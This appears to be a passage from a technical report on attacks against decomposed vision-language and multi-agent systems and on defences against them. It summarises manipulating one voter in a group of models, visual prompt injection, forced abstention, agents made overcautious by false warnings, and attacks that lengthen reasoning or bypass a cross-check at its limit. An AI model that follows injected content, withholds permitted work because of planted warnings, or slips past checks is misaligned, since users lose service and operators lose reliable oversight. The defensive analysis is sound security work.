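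*Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) studies attacks on one member of a group of language models that discuss a question and vote. The attack succeeded less often as the group grew, up to 101 members, because the majority could outvote the manipulated member. In another test, where a third of the members were copies of the target model, the attack spread more easily in groups of 15 than in groups of three.

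The second test is closer to what a VLM does when it answers sub-questions. A corrupted encoding makes some of the replies wrong, so asking more questions produces more wrong replies as well as more right ones. The comparison is loose because the models in a debate read each other's messages, whereas PDA's sub-answers are separate.

For closed questions, a fixed rule in ordinary code is the safer default for turning replies into a verdict. It always gives the same verdict for the same replies, so a tester can list every combination that produces a false verdict. An attacker can make the same list and choose the combination that is easiest to produce. Voting on each condition before applying the rule would force the attacker to change more replies.

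A language model is more useful for interpreting open answers, such as deciding whether "clear" and "translucent" mean the same thing. The code can then apply the rule to the interpreted answers. PDA's caption prompt also limits the helper by letting it change a claim only if a reply directly contradicts it, or if at least two replies support a specific alternative and none opposes it. An "unclear" reply changes nothing. One false "no" can still cause an unnecessary edit, so requiring two contradictions would be more cautious.

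### Attacks that aim for disagreement

An attacker needs less control to stop a system from giving a verdict than to make it give a particular false one. If the system abstains whenever replies conflict, spoiling any one of them may be enough. Some people may have good reasons to stop a system. *Leave My Images Alone* (2026) proposes using visual prompt injection to prevent models from analysing images.

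*ConfGuard* (2026) reports forced abstention in a different kind of system, a language-model agent that plans maintenance from sensor readings. Altered readings made it abstain on 96.1% of queries in one setting and 98.8% in another. The agent's average abstention rate had a guaranteed limit, but only on clean data. The result shows that such attacks can work, but not how often PDA or DeCC would abstain.

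Attackers can also disrupt agreement within a group of models or exploit the models' caution. *TAMAS* (2025), a set of tests for groups of language models, includes an attack in which some members contradict the others so that the group leaves its task unfinished. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) examines false warnings that make tool-using agents hold back. Prompts that stress caution can make this problem worse. One remedy the paper tests is to check where a warning came from, but an agent could then ignore a genuine restriction because its source seemed untrustworthy.

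For a decomposed VLM, the practical effect would depend on what happens to flagged images. Suppose a service handles 10,000 images a day and a person spends three minutes on each flagged one.

| | 2% flagged | 30% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged images per day | 200 | 3,000 |
| Review time | 10 hours | 150 hours |
| Reviewers needed, at 7.5 hours each | 2 | 20 |
| Time for two reviewers to clear one day's flags | less than a day | 10 days |

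If the check flagged 2% of ordinary images and 96% of altered ones, the attacker would have to supply about 2,980 of the 10,000 images to raise the overall flag rate to 30%. Only about 140 of the 3,000 flagged images would be ordinary, but they would wait in the same queue as the altered ones. Under pressure to clear the queue, an operator might loosen the check or start accepting answers without review, so an attack on availability could also let wrong answers through.

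A jump of this size is at least easy to notice. If flags occur independently at a rate of 2%, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 14, so even 300 flags would stand out from the usual 200. In practice, flags tend to cluster, for instance when one user uploads many dark photographs, so an operator should measure the normal spread first. *ConfGuard* similarly argues that an abstention rate well above the normal spread across machines is evidence of an attack.

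Capping how many images each account can send for review would limit the load. A separate queue for the most serious decisions would keep them from waiting behind the rest.

### Attacks that raise the cost

Disagreement can also make a system do more work. With Idefics2, DeCC's two reasoners disagreed on 25.3% of A-OKVQA questions and 36.6% of VCR questions, and each disagreement triggered a second round. The table shows the effect of forcing a second round on every question, calculated from Yang and colleagues' timings.

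| Dataset | First round | Second round | Average in ordinary use | Second round every time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 4.0 s | 4.6 s | 5.2 s | 8.6 s | 66% |
| VCR | 5.0 s | 5.2 s | 6.9 s | 10.2 s | 48% |

The increase is modest because DeCC stops after two rounds. An attacker could slow VALD down more, since an image that triggers its full procedure takes about twelve times as long as one that passes the early check. PDA always asks 15 sub-questions, so it requires a lot of computation, but an attacker can't increase the number of questions by causing disagreement.

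Attackers can make the system use more computation by lengthening its replies, even when its answers agree. *OTora* (2026) describes attacks that make an agent reason for much longer but still complete its task correctly, so a cross-check would find nothing wrong with the answers. Limits on reply length, rounds and total time per image would cap the extra computation, but the system also needs a policy for questions that reach a limit. If it returned the unchecked direct answer, an attacker could bypass the cross-check by pushing a question to the limit, so abstaining is safer when a wrong answer could do serious harm.

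### Safety filters and privacy

A safety filter that checks each sub-question separately may miss the purpose of the whole request, so the system should also check the original question and the final answer.

Using extra models may also expose the user's data to more companies. In question answering, PDA's helper gets the original question and all the sub-answers. It doesn't get the image, but 15 sub-answers about a photograph of a medical letter could reveal most of the private information in it. DeCC's decomposer receives the image itself. If separate companies run these models, each may keep the data under its own rules.

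Running the helper on the user's own computer avoids sending this text to another company. Qwen2.5-14B can run locally, and it did nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini when PDA's developers compared helpers on VQA-v2. It might do less well when it also has to write sub-questions.

The decomposer can also reduce exposure by asking only for what the original question requires. For example, to check whether a driving licence has expired, the system needs the expiry date but not the holder's name or address.
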